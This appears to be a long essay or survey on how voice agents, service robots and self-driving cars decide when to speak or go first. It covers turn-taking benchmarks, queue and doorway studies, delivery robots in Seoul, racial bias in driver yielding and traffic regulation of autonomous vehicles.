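A pause can be appropriate after one question but wrong after another. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) introduces TACT, a benchmark that tests whether voice models can distinguish these cases. It has 9,728 episodes (73.2 hours), most of them from five public collections of conversations. Each episode leads up to a moment when the system must either speak or wait. The system also gets a profile of the speaker, drawn from other recordings, including how long they usually pause.

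Three to five people labelled the speaker's intent in each episode. The speaker might want an immediate answer or want the listener to think first. They might also be asking a rhetorical question, holding the floor, or inviting a backchannel (a brief response such as "mm-hm") or other help, or they might have abandoned the turn. A language model's judgement counts for 30% of the final label. The intent was unclear from the transcript alone in 38% of episodes, and the speaker's profile settled more than half of those.

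For each intent, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated what share of people would have replied by each moment, from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it. The system's value at each moment is 1 if it has started to reply and 0 if it hasn't. The scoring rule squares the difference between this value and the share of people, then adds up the squares over the whole period, giving more weight to the times when people usually start to reply.

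The penalty for staying silent depends on the question, which a fixed time limit doesn't account for. Within 1.5 seconds of "What time does it close?", about 95% of people would have answered, so the penalty at that point is 0.95², or about 0.9, if the system is still silent, and almost nothing if it has started speaking. After a rhetorical question such as "Who would have thought it?", only 15% of people are expected to reply at all, and fewer than half of those within 1.5 seconds. The share who would have answered by then is therefore below 7.5%, so the penalty is less than 0.01 for staying silent and more than 0.85 for having started.

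The best of the eleven systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. The main problem was that systems replied too eagerly. People replied within a second to 78% of direct questions but only 7% of rhetorical ones, while Moshi replied that fast to at least 95% of both. The systems were also too slow to help when a speaker invited a backchannel. People came in before the end of the turn 63% of the time, compared with 14% for the best system.

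The systems also didn't adapt to the person they were talking to. Shamsaie and Modarressi swapped the profiles of speakers with opposite habits and measured how much response times changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. The change was 0.23 for people and 0.024 or less for every system. If a written description of one speaker's pauses barely changes a system's timing, a description of a town's habits may well have little effect too.

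TACT's rankings correlated better with human judgements than the older pass-or-fail measures did (0.81 compared with 0.46). Its absolute scores are harder to interpret. Under the published formula, a system that never spoke should get about 0.6 for timing even after direct questions, but TACT gives such a system only 0.06 for smooth turn-taking, a category in which timing counts most. The counts of early and late replies don't depend on the formula, so they are better evidence that the systems are too eager.

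### English, Japanese and French

Fukuda and colleagues tested seven English and two Japanese models in casual conversation and in question answering. The table shows five of them. The takeover rate is the percentage of cases in which the model started to speak. It should be high after a finished turn and low during a pause.

| Model | Chat: takeover after a turn (%) | Chat: takeover in a pause (%) | Chat: average delay (s) | Questions: takeover after a turn (%) | Questions: average delay (s) |
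|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (English) | 73.1 | 25.5 | 1.60 | 79.8 | 1.79 |
| PersonaPlex (English) | 89.2 | 33.3 | 1.41 | 90.2 | 0.35 |
| Freeze-Omni (English) | 80.0 | 61.8 | 2.66 | 85.4 | 2.24 |
| J-Moshi (Japanese) | 31.5 | 22.8 | 1.90 | 77.9 | 0.87 |
| LLM-jp-Moshi (Japanese) | 84.0 | 69.1 | 2.26 | 84.1 | 1.87 |

The Japanese models were worse than the English Moshi models at telling a finished turn from a pause, but the table gives little evidence that Japanese turns are harder to predict. The two Japanese models were tested on the same recordings, yet their takeover rates after a turn differed by more than 50 points. Freeze-Omni, an English model, had nearly as much trouble with pauses as LLM-jp-Moshi.

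The test material also matters. The chat recordings come from unrelated English and Japanese collections, while the questions come from a single English source, translated for the Japanese version and presented in synthetic speech. The takeover rates of J-Moshi and Moshi were within 2 points of each other on the questions but more than 40 points apart in chat.

Testing a voice agent on isolated clips can understate how well it distinguishes a finished turn from a pause. Without any earlier conversation, Moshi's takeover rate was only 2.5 points higher after a finished turn than during a pause. When the researchers supplied the real conversation up to that point, the difference rose to 54 points.

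Fukuda and colleagues also compared the timing of each reply in the chats with when the person in the recording had replied. The nine models' average errors ranged from 1.4 to 4.0 seconds. Average Danish and Japanese response times differ by less than half a second, so these models are too imprecise for anyone to tell whether they follow a local rhythm.

*From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (Soltani and Boulianne, 2026) compares voice models' results in French with their results on an English benchmark. The two French tests draw on phone calls between Canadian French speakers, mostly family and friends, and on hotel and tourist enquiries in European French. Most timing measures were similar in both languages. Freeze-Omni, for example, spoke during 53% of pauses in the English test and 54% in both French ones. The models' replies, however, were much worse in French. PersonaPlex's replies to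 interruptions scored 4.7 out of 5 in English and about 0.15 in French, which it wasn't built to speak.

Takeover rates measure only whether a model spoke, not whether a French listener found the timing natural, so similar rates don't show that the right timing is the same in both languages. Some results did differ between the languages. For example, PersonaPlex's average delay after a finished turn rose from 0.3 seconds in English to 0.9 in the Canadian calls and 1.1 in the hotel enquiries.

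In the recordings themselves, the other person spoke during 19% of the pauses in the Canadian calls and 4% in the hotel enquiries. The difference could reflect Canadian and European French, but friends chatting on the phone probably also feel freer to speak during a pause than someone taking a booking. Soltani and Boulianne acknowledge that the recordings they compare differ in subject and formality as well as language.

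To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to test one model that speaks both languages well, using recordings of similar people doing the same task. They would also need people's timing in each language as a baseline. The French study tests the same model on different recordings. The question-answering test in M3-DuplexBench uses similar material but different models.

### Dialects, groups and seniority

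Whether voice agents adapt their timing to a dialect is largely untested. In *SPEARBench*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the accent of an answer matched that of the question. They concluded that no model followed the question's accent, but their figures don't clearly show this. People scored 0.53 and the seven models scored between 0.28 and 0.54, so the highest-scoring model matched accents about as much as people did. Matching someone's accent isn't always desirable, and accent scores don't show how long an agent should wait before speaking.

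TACT comes closer to testing timing across varieties of English. Its best system scored 0.07 lower with Indian English speakers than with North American ones, while people scored about the same with speakers from every region. The system therefore seems to handle some speakers worse, but the scores don't show whether it misjudged their pauses, accents or words. 凤凰网科技 reported that Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live would start offering dialect adaptation in early December. Users will need to check whether this changes its timing as well as its speech.

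These tests also mostly leave out group conversation. TACT includes recordings of meetings, but splits them into exchanges between two people. With two people, it is clear who should answer a question. In a group, the agent must work out whether the speaker was addressing it, and if the speaker addressed nobody in particular, whoever starts first gets the turn. An agent that can reply in a fifth of a second could take most of these open turns, because people need longer to prepare. It would have to wait deliberately to give them a chance.

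In some communities, rank rather than speed decides who takes an open turn. Sacks and colleagues quote a 1964 account by the anthropologist Ethel Albert of a society where people in a group speak in order of rank, and in order of age if their ranks are equal. A junior speaker begins by agreeing with the senior one and may then say the opposite. If the senior person is very old and weak, a son may speak first but has to explain why. None of these benchmarks tests such a rule. To follow it, an agent would have to know who outranks whom and where it ranks itself, and stay silent during gaps that would invite it to speak in other communities.

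## How should robots share corridors, doorways and queues?

Strangers in a queue keep an order without anyone in charge, as people do in conversation. The psychologist Leon Mann called queues a miniature social system in "Queue Culture" (1969), as Queuerite recounts. The order matters most when there isn't enough for everyone. Mann studied one sale of football tickets in Melbourne where 22 queues shared 12,500 tickets, with a limit of four per person. If everyone bought four, the tickets would run out after the 142nd person in each queue, so anyone who pushed in could leave a stranger further back without a ticket.

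Scholars usually attribute unwritten order to close-knit groups whose members can punish one another. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) points out that this explanation doesn't fit queues, where people may never meet again, so they have to defend the order on the spot.

### Who objects when someone pushes in?

Stanley Milgram and his colleagues tested this in a study published in 1986. They pushed into 129 queues at train stations, betting shops and other places in New York, as Jarrett (2008) recounts in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*. In 10% of the queues someone tapped, pulled or pushed the intruder, in 21% someone objected aloud, and in 15% people showed their disapproval in other ways. With two intruders instead of one, the share of queues with any objection almost doubled, to 91%, according to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*

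People were far more likely to react to someone who cut in directly in front of them than to someone who cut in several places ahead, though both delayed them equally. In some queues, Milgram's team also had a colleague stand directly behind the intruder and do nothing. People further back then objected less often. They seem to have left it to the person directly behind the intruder to object.

A robot that never objects to queue-jumping would probably have the same effect as Milgram's silent colleagues. People who wanted to push in would learn to do it in front of the robot, which would also delay everyone behind it. A robot in a queue may therefore need to say "Excuse me, there's a line", even if its user is in no hurry.

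Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans queueing overnight for concert places to imagine someone pushing in. The fans were equally upset whether the intruder joined in front of them or behind them. An intruder behind you doesn't delay you, so the fans evidently cared about the first-come, first-served rule as well as their own places. But people who are upset don't always speak up, and people who sleep on a pavement for a concert may care more about the rule than people buying bread.

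### Who is in the queue?

A newcomer can see who is standing in line but not who else has a place in it. Someone who goes back for a forgotten carton of milk can usually return to their place if they told the person behind them or left a basket. A friend may hold a place for one person but probably not for six. Some shops have no visible line. In Spain, for example, a newcomer may ask who is last, remember that person and then stand anywhere. A robot that joined behind the nearest customer there would be pushing in.

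In some places, you can pay someone to hold your place in a queue. A writer for Open describes doing this at the post office for two or three dollars, a practice from the Soviet era, and working in a café until it was nearly their turn. Most evidence on how queues differ between countries is anecdotal like this, so a robot can learn more from local people than from published figures.

People also make exceptions for need. In an emergency room, a patient with a small cut doesn't mind if someone with a broken leg goes first, as Professor Haslam explains in Pursuit's *Now we know*. Customers in a bank may let someone who gives an urgent reason go ahead, while people in other queues reject any attempt to cut in. *Cutting in Line* (2016) models when such exceptions can last without a manager to enforce them.

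One reason people let someone in a hurry go first may be that they visit the same place repeatedly and can expect the favour back. Suppose that letting someone past delays you by two minutes and saves them two minutes, but a minute is worth five times as much to a person in a hurry. If a minute is normally worth 1 unit, you lose 2 units and they gain 10. If others let you past when you are in a hurry as often as you do the same for them, you gain 8 units for each pair of favours. This stops working if people invent excuses, because the time saved is then worth no more than the time lost. It also works badly at a one-off sale, where nobody expects the favour to be returned. People would soon stop believing a robot that called every delivery urgent.

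### Meeting a robot at a door

Two parties can usually pass each other in a corridor if each keeps to one side, though which side varies between places. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) lists earlier studies which found that a robot that passed too close invaded people's personal space, while one that took a very wide detour looked inefficient. Only one can go through a door at a time, so someone has to wait.

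In *After You*, Thomas and Vaughan (2018) had 20 people carry paperwork through a doorway while a wheeled robot came the other way. Whoever started closer to the door was supposed to go first, which was the person on the way out and the robot on the way back. When the two met, the robot backed up 15 cm, paused for two seconds if it had priority or eight if it didn't, and then tried to go through. If the person came forward, the robot reversed and turned aside.

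The robot nearly always let people go first when it was their turn. When it was the robot's turn, people who were free to choose gave way only about half the time. Some said they recognised its right to go first, and others worried about damaging it.

*Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (Thomas, 2019) reports a second study, with another 20 people, in which the robot estimated in advance who should go first. It then either pulled aside well before the door to let the person through, or sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second to go first itself. It also signalled its intentions with coloured lights and chirps.

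| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| People gave way on the robot's turn (%) | 50.8 | 65.4 |
| Participants who always gave way | 6 | 8 |
| Participants who never did unless told to | 5 | 3 |
| Time until both arrived, if the person gave way (s) | 14.3 | 12.8 |
| Time until both arrived, if not (s) | 19.6 | 18.7 |

The rise from 51% to 65% could easily be due to chance. The redesign also changed the robot's speed, lights, sounds and timing all at once, so we can't tell which helped. Giving way saved five or six seconds of the person's and the robot's time combined, but someone who pushed ahead probably arrived sooner and left the robot to reverse.

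Thomas thinks the more assertive robot divided people. Three participants said that a robot should never have priority, compared with one in the first study, though that difference is too small to show a trend. Some who gave way felt that the robot had forced them to, and resented it. Their resentment matters because a company that counted only who went first would record these encounters as successes.

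### What may a robot say to someone in its way?

Many designers have avoided this question by making the robot give way. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), people barely notice the ideal robot, and it waits outside a narrow door if a person gets there first. But some people don't move on, as in *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social skills in which a robot on an errand finds someone standing in a doorway on the phone. The robot passes if it asks, suggests who should go first or persuades the person to move, and then finishes the errand. It fails if it forces its way through or waits forever, as a robot with the freezing problem might.

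Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, tested two ways for a robot to ask to go first. They showed 335 people online a video in which the viewer, carrying heavy shopping, and a humanoid robot delivering food both wanted a small lift that had room for only one of them. Participants first read either that the robot would wait for people or that its makers had programmed it to be dominant and not always wait. In the first round, the robot said nothing. In the second, it said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and explained that the food was getting cold. Anyone who saw the robot take the lift then had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose to let the robot go first.

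| What participants had read | No request | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot will wait | 34–38 | 62–68 | 50–56 |
| The robot may go first | 40–48 | 83 | 65 |

Asking seems to help a lot, but the request always came in the second round, so repetition may explain part of the rise. Babel and colleagues conclude that the polite request was more acceptable than the command but no more effective, because none of their three separate comparisons was statistically significant. Combined, however, the comparisons give about 71% for the polite request and 57% for the command, a difference that chance alone would produce only about once in a hundred studies. What people had read made a similar difference (74% against 59%).

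People who had read that the robot was dominant may have seen little point in competing with it for the lift, rather than respecting it more. On average, they put the chance that it would go first at 75%. This is another example of Schelling's commitment, and it has the same drawback as on a narrow street. People who had wanted the lift themselves liked the robot much less when it took the lift.

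An earlier virtual-reality experiment with 57 people, by some of the same researchers, also found that people at first considered polite requests more acceptable than commands. A household robot asked people to step aside so that it could clean, and made a second request only if they refused. The difference in acceptance had disappeared by the second trial. The order and wording of the requests made no difference to how many people complied, so a robot loses little by asking politely first.

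### Who makes room on the pavement?

For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Pedestrians usually stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robots kept going. If somebody was in the way, a robot honked or announced, "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass," but it went silently around dogs, boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a man who was handing out leaflets and looking at his phone, but made a detour around a barking dog. Cheon and Shin call this pattern *robot privilege*.

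The robots could evidently go around people too, so their makers had chosen to have people move. The burden of moving falls most heavily on those who use the street every day. One cargo driver had learned to move his cart at lunchtime, when two robots came past together. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) likewise conclude that delivery robots get through because people on the street make the effort to let them pass.

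Most pedestrians can step aside for a robot quickly. Suppose that this takes a person one second, while going around them would take the robot three. It then saves time overall if the person moves. But a wheelchair user may have to go back to the last dropped kerb, which could take a minute. If more than about 3% of the people a robot meets are in that position, relying on everyone to move wastes more time than it saves. The robot would do better to go around anyone who doesn't move at once than to honk at them again, because they may not be able to move.

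Stopping can also block people. The robots in Seoul got stuck on drainage grates, ramps and tactile paving, the raised strips that guide blind pedestrians. A blind person following the strips could walk into a stalled robot.

Both districts are official test areas, where a government programme exempts the robots from traffic and privacy laws that would otherwise keep them off the street. The exemption lets the robots use the pavement but does not require people to make way for them.

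### Does a robot keep its sender's place?

Suppose a woman sends a robot to queue for her at a bakery, and another customer arrives after it. If she had come herself, she would have been ahead of that customer. It isn't obvious that she should lose her place because she sent a robot.

People already let stand-ins and even shopping baskets hold places, and nobody thinks the basket has rights, so the robot doesn't need any either. The claim belongs to the woman, who may have sent a robot because she can't stand for long. People seem to forget about the sender, though. In *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and Winkle, 2024), participants in several conflicts with a robot gave it more priority when they could see that it represented a person. In the lift study, people in three of the six groups were about 20 percentage points more willing to make way for an imagined human courier than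 for the robot.

A robot that let every person past could wait a long time. At a hypothetical counter, serving a customer takes two minutes on average, people arrive at random and the staff are busy 80% of the time. A customer who keeps their place waits 8 minutes on average, while a robot that lets everyone past waits 40. If the staff are busy 90% of the time, the waits rise to 18 minutes and three hours.

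One argument for putting people first is that a customer who stands in line for 20 minutes loses that time, while someone who sends a robot can spend it on something else. The sender could also use several robots. At the Melbourne ticket sale, ten robots could have bought 40 tickets for someone who stayed at home. Thomas adds a sceptic's argument that a robot is only a tool of its owners and developers, who want the public to treat it courteously but accept no duties in return. Babel and colleagues also worry that older people and others who can't stand for long might have to wait because of an assertive robot.

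Whether a robot gives way should depend heavily on how much its user would lose. At a door or on a pavement, the loss is usually a few seconds, so the robot should normally let people go first. In *Exploring Machine-like Behaviors for Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation in Elevators*, Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) take a similar view of lifts. They want robots to get their tasks done without disrupting people's routines. But if a robot always gives way in a queue, its user might never get the bread she sent it to buy. In queues, the robot should therefore keep its place ahead of people who arrive later, but let past anyone who has an urgent need or can't stand for long.

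A robot has a reasonable claim to hold a place in a queue for the one person who sent it if local custom lets people hold places for absent friends or paying customers. If everyone has to wait in person, it has no such claim, even if it asks politely.

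## Should an agent follow a local custom that is illegal or unfair?

Some local customs about who goes first are illegal, and others put the same people last every time. An agent that learns from local people will pick up these customs along with harmless ones, such as holding a place in a bakery queue, so its makers have to decide which ones it should follow.

### Four kinds of custom

Some customs fill a gap in the law. New Zealand has no rule about who goes first when two cars meet between rows of parked cars on a hill, so a driver who lets the car coming uphill go first breaks no law. An agent that can learn such a custom has good reason to follow it.

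In other customs, drivers *waive a legal right*. A driver with priority who waves someone through gives up a few seconds of their own time, as in the Pittsburgh left. But drivers can waive only their own priority. If you stop and wave a pedestrian across a road with two lanes in your direction, the driver in the other lane hasn't agreed to stop, and your car may hide the pedestrian from them. An agent should therefore check the other lanes before it makes or accepts such an offer.

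Some customs break a rule. In many places, drivers roll through stop signs when the road looks clear, and people there expect it.

Finally, some customs *treat people unequally*, as when drivers give way less often to Black pedestrians. Unequal treatment can be fair, as when people let someone who can't stand for long go ahead in a queue, and the others usually accept the reason. But nobody could reasonably ask a pedestrian to accept a longer wait because of her skin colour. The drivers' custom may also be illegal, since the law often requires them to stop at a crosswalk.

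### What experts would have a car do

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, nearly all from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Several wanted cars to adapt to local norms, though the paper cites only one of them on yielding, a Dutch social scientist. An American safety consultant said cars should obey the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, such as at roundabouts.

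The two may not disagree much. The consultant objected to copying unsafe habits, but would let a car break the speed limit if keeping to it made driving more dangerous.

The researchers also showed the experts a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist who was riding at half its speed. The opposite lane was empty, but double yellow lines prohibited crossing into it. Only one expert, the law specialist, said explicitly that the car should stay behind. Suryana and colleagues cite six who thought it should overtake. Some of them argued that a car following closely makes a cyclist uncomfortable, and that holding up traffic also creates risks. Another expert pointed out that British law already makes such an exception, allowing drivers to overtake a cyclist who is riding below 10 mph.

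These interviews are better for finding the reasons behind opinions than for measuring how common those opinions are. About half of the 35 people the researchers contacted took part, and they were experts on the cars rather than people who live with them.

### Predictability or accountability?

The best argument for following an illegal custom is that other people rely on it. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may follow too closely and rear-end the car when it stops. On the hill street, two drivers with opposite conventions did worse than two drivers with no convention, regardless of which convention was legal. A car can also hold up everyone behind it if it is the only one obeying a rule.

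The best argument for keeping to the law is that some people can't rely on the custom. A blind pedestrian may listen for a car to stop as the law requires, and a visitor may expect it to. The law is also public, so a court can check whether a car obeyed it, whereas a company may keep its list of tolerated violations secret.

The number of cars also matters. Suppose that rolling through a stop sign saves two seconds and injures someone once in every 50 million times. A driver who rolls through five stop signs a day would injure someone about once in 27,000 years. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each roll through 100 a day would injure about three people a year. The risk at each sign is the same, but the company running the fleet can foresee the injuries and would be accepting them to save time.

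An agent can often avoid the conflict by going first only when both law and custom allow it. If the law gives it priority but locals expect it to wait, it waits. It also waits when only custom gives it priority, unless the other driver clearly gives way. When both cars stop, this delays them by a few seconds. At a stop sign, the agent can brake early and gently so that the driver behind has time to react. I would make an exception only where breaking the rule makes somebody safer, as overtaking the cyclist might.

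### Right of way is given, not taken

Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, turned a similar idea into a formal safety model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), expresses the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, as five rules. One of them is that right of way is given, not taken.

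This rule forbids a car to go ahead, even when it has priority, if the other party isn't yielding. For instance, a car with a green light may not drive into one that is still in the junction. Intel (2019), which owned Mobileye at the time, described an unspoken social contract among drivers that includes giving up the right of way when others claim it. On the hill street, the climbing car would have to stop if the descending car kept coming, whatever the custom. In Pittsburgh, a car could turn left once the oncoming driver had held back, but it couldn't turn in the hope that the driver would brake.

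RSS also specifies when two cars coming towards each other are too close. It assumes that each may speed up during its response time ρ, at a rate of up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. From a speed *v*, each car needs

*v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b*

metres to stop, and the safe distance is the sum for both cars. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h), with ρ at half a second, *a* at 2 and *b* at 4 metres per second squared, each needs 7.25 metres, so the safe distance is 14.5. If *b* is only 2, it rises to 23.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

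The formula determines when both cars must brake but not who goes first afterwards. Under RSS, a car on the wrong side of the road should brake harder, but where two cars share a single lane, neither is on the wrong side. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) criticises RSS more broadly for not defining right of way or when it passes from one party to another. According to that paper, most drivers without a clearer rule let whoever can occupy the space faster and more easily go first, much like the drivers at Sugden's bridge. An agent that follows RSS therefore still has to learn the local custom.

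A car that gives up its priority whenever someone claims it is also easy to exploit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car should never make anyone else slow down, because such a car would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) draws from this a sixth rule that a car changing lanes shouldn't wait forever for a perfect gap. How hard the car may push depends partly on local custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

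### What the law says now

California allows a driverless car to break traffic law only for safety. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its system is designed to obey the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users. Saving time or fitting in with local drivers isn't enough. RSS has a narrower exception, which Mobileye says lets a car violate traffic law to escape a collision if this doesn't cause another accident.

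Until recently, California police could do little when a driverless car broke the law. According to EVMagz, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because state law required a human driver. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass it on to the department, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The memo mentions no fine, but repeated or severe violations can cost a company its permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

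Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car must also be able to drive itself legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore doesn't require perfect compliance, but a company that programmed its cars to roll through every stop sign would find it hard to argue that the risk was acceptably low.

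A similar United Nations standard is not yet in force. A UN vehicle forum approved it in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). The law firm Shoosmiths says automated cars would have to comply with traffic rules and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

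The draft's paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic also covers cars that give way too much. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that ordinary driving, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn across traffic, doesn't count as disruption. Under a rule against unreasonable disruption, a car couldn't satisfy the law just by stopping for everyone.

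### When drivers yield less to Black pedestrians

*Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, treat pedestrians differently by race. Three Black and three White men, dressed alike, took turns crossing at a marked crosswalk without a traffic light. About twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

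Two later experiments by Coughenour and colleagues in the Las Vegas area give weaker support. In one, published in 2017, a Black woman and a White woman crossed in a richer and a poorer neighbourhood. In the richer one, after the women had stepped into the road, more cars drove through the crosswalk in front of the Black woman than in front of the White woman. Because the experiment used only one woman of each race, some other difference between them could explain the result. In the other, from 2020, drivers yielded to White pedestrians 31% of the time and to non-White pedestrians 25% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiments point the same way, but they involved few pedestrians and only two metropolitan areas, so the size of the bias elsewhere is uncertain.

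An agent trained by imitation could easily learn this pattern. Suppose that drivers in the recordings stop for 60% of White pedestrians and 40% of Black pedestrians. On average, 0.67 cars then pass a White pedestrian before one stops, and 1.5 pass a Black pedestrian. A policy that reproduced these rates would be as biased as the drivers, and one that always chose the more likely action would be far more biased. If nothing else distinguished the scenes, it would stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrian.

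Hiding skin colour from the policy helps but may not be enough. Many driving policies receive only the position and movement of each pedestrian. But if drivers often ignore someone, she may learn to wait further from the kerb, and the policy could then classify her as not wanting to cross. It could also learn to yield less in certain neighbourhoods. And if the car's cameras took longer to detect darker-skinned people at night, the car would brake later for them even if the policy were fair.

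To correct the bias, engineers need a better target than what drivers did, such as stopping for everyone waiting at a crosswalk. They can set this target through an explicit rule or a penalty in training. Stopping for half of each group would also be equal, but it would treat White pedestrians worse than before and still leave many people waiting. The engineers should then check for bias by running the same simulated scene with only the pedestrian's appearance changed. Checking on real streets is harder because they would need about 1,500 encounters with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between stopping rates of 60% and 55%. They would also have to record the apparent race of people who never agreed to it.

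### How a fleet can change the custom

One driver who ignores a custom has little effect on it, but a company can change how thousands of cars drive at once. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo could change how its cars yield just as quickly.

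A fleet can make a custom useless without being a majority, as can visitors who keep to the opposite convention. If all the human drivers in a town follow uphill-first and the fleet follows downhill-first, the fleet can do this with about 15% of traffic, given the hill street's original payoffs.

A custom can also drift without anyone intending it. Suppose a company retrains its cars every year on new recordings of human drivers, but sets the cars to yield 5 percentage points less often than those drivers do, so that they keep moving. If the fleet is 20% of traffic, the average driver yields one point less often than the average human. If people gradually match what they see around them, yielding falls by a point a year, or ten points in a decade, even though the company only ever aimed for its cars to yield slightly less than people. The company could detect the drift by comparing new recordings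 with ones from before its cars arrived.

The same influence could weaken an unfair custom. In the crosswalk example, if a fifth of cars stopped for everyone, the average number of cars passing a Black pedestrian before one stopped would fall from 1.5 to 0.92, and the number passing a White pedestrian would fall from 0.67 to 0.47. The gap would shrink by almost half, even if human drivers behaved as before. These figures are calculations rather than observations, and people might respond differently, for instance by overtaking the cars that stop.

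### Who should decide?

Companies know most about how their cars behave and can correct it fastest, but their customers often benefit from violations that leave other people worse off. Christopher White, who heads a cycling group in San Francisco, told reporters that robotaxi companies call stopping in bike lanes normal practice that customers expect, according to road.cc. Waymo disputes his account, saying that its cars take the safest action available and often circle the block to find a better spot. Small fines may not change such habits, because a large company can treat them as a running cost. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that the company received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, costing it $957,008, or about $115 each.

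Regulators answer to the public and have stronger powers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the power to limit a fleet's size, location and speed. But a state agency is unlikely to know who goes first on a particular hill. The state's rules require companies to tell local authorities in writing which roads their cars will use and when. A company could also list in that notice the customs its cars will follow on those roads, so that residents could correct the list.

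Residents know the customs best, and they should have the most say where a custom only fills a gap in the law. They shouldn't be able to vote for one that makes Black pedestrians wait longer, because most voters wouldn't have to wait longer themselves. If residents want cars to roll through a stop sign, they can ask the council to replace it with a give-way sign. The council can then check whether drivers can see far enough along the crossing road, and the new rule would apply to both people and machines.

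## How can compliance with local conventions be tested?

A company could publish a list of the customs its cars are meant to follow, but residents would also want evidence that the cars follow them. Counting crashes isn't enough, since the self-play cars in Tartu never collided in their test scenes, even though the wrong car gave way in most of them.

### What to measure at the gap

When a self-driving car meets another car on the hill street, a tester should record five things separately:

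- how close the cars came to a crash
- how long each party waited
- whether the right one went first
- whether the other driver could tell what the car was about to do
- how local people judged its behaviour

A car that stops for everyone does well on the first and badly on the second. A car that speeds up to take its rightful turn gets the order right but may frighten the other driver. Delays to the car's passenger and to other people need separate figures, because a car that saves its passenger five seconds by delaying someone else five seconds leaves the total unchanged.

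*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight principles for robots that move among people. A robot should be safe, comfortable to be near, easy to understand and polite. It should also comply with social norms, understand others, take the initiative when nobody else does, and adapt its behavior to the context. The paper recommends a standard set of measures that software can compute from movement, such as collisions, time stalled, time to the goal and the smallest distance to a person. These measures don't include who went first, so a tester has to record that, along with who should have gone first by local custom.

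A researcher could test whether the agent made its intention clear by stopping a video two seconds before the cars reach the gap and asking local drivers who will go first. If they predict correctly 95% of the time for human drivers but only 70% for the agent, the agent is hard to predict, even if every encounter ended well.

Francis and colleagues consider ratings from people who experienced the encounter the gold standard, but the ratings depend on who gives them. Some researchers told them of robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way, in effect forming a local convention of their own. A robot that passes a test among them may therefore fail on the street outside. Students on a campus full of robots may also be unusually forgiving.

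### How an average can mislead

Suppose two towns agree about who goes first in 80% of scenes and require opposite actions in the other 20%. An agent that always follows town A's customs scores 100% in town A and 80% in town B. It averages 90% without knowing anything about how town B differs.

A *contrast pair* tests whether an agent takes the locale into account. It is the same scene set in two locales where the accepted action differs. An agent that always takes the same action gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. Any other agent that ignores the locale also scores 50% on average. If it goes with probability *p* in both versions, it is right with probability *p* where it should go and 1 − *p* where it should wait, and the average is one half whatever *p* is.

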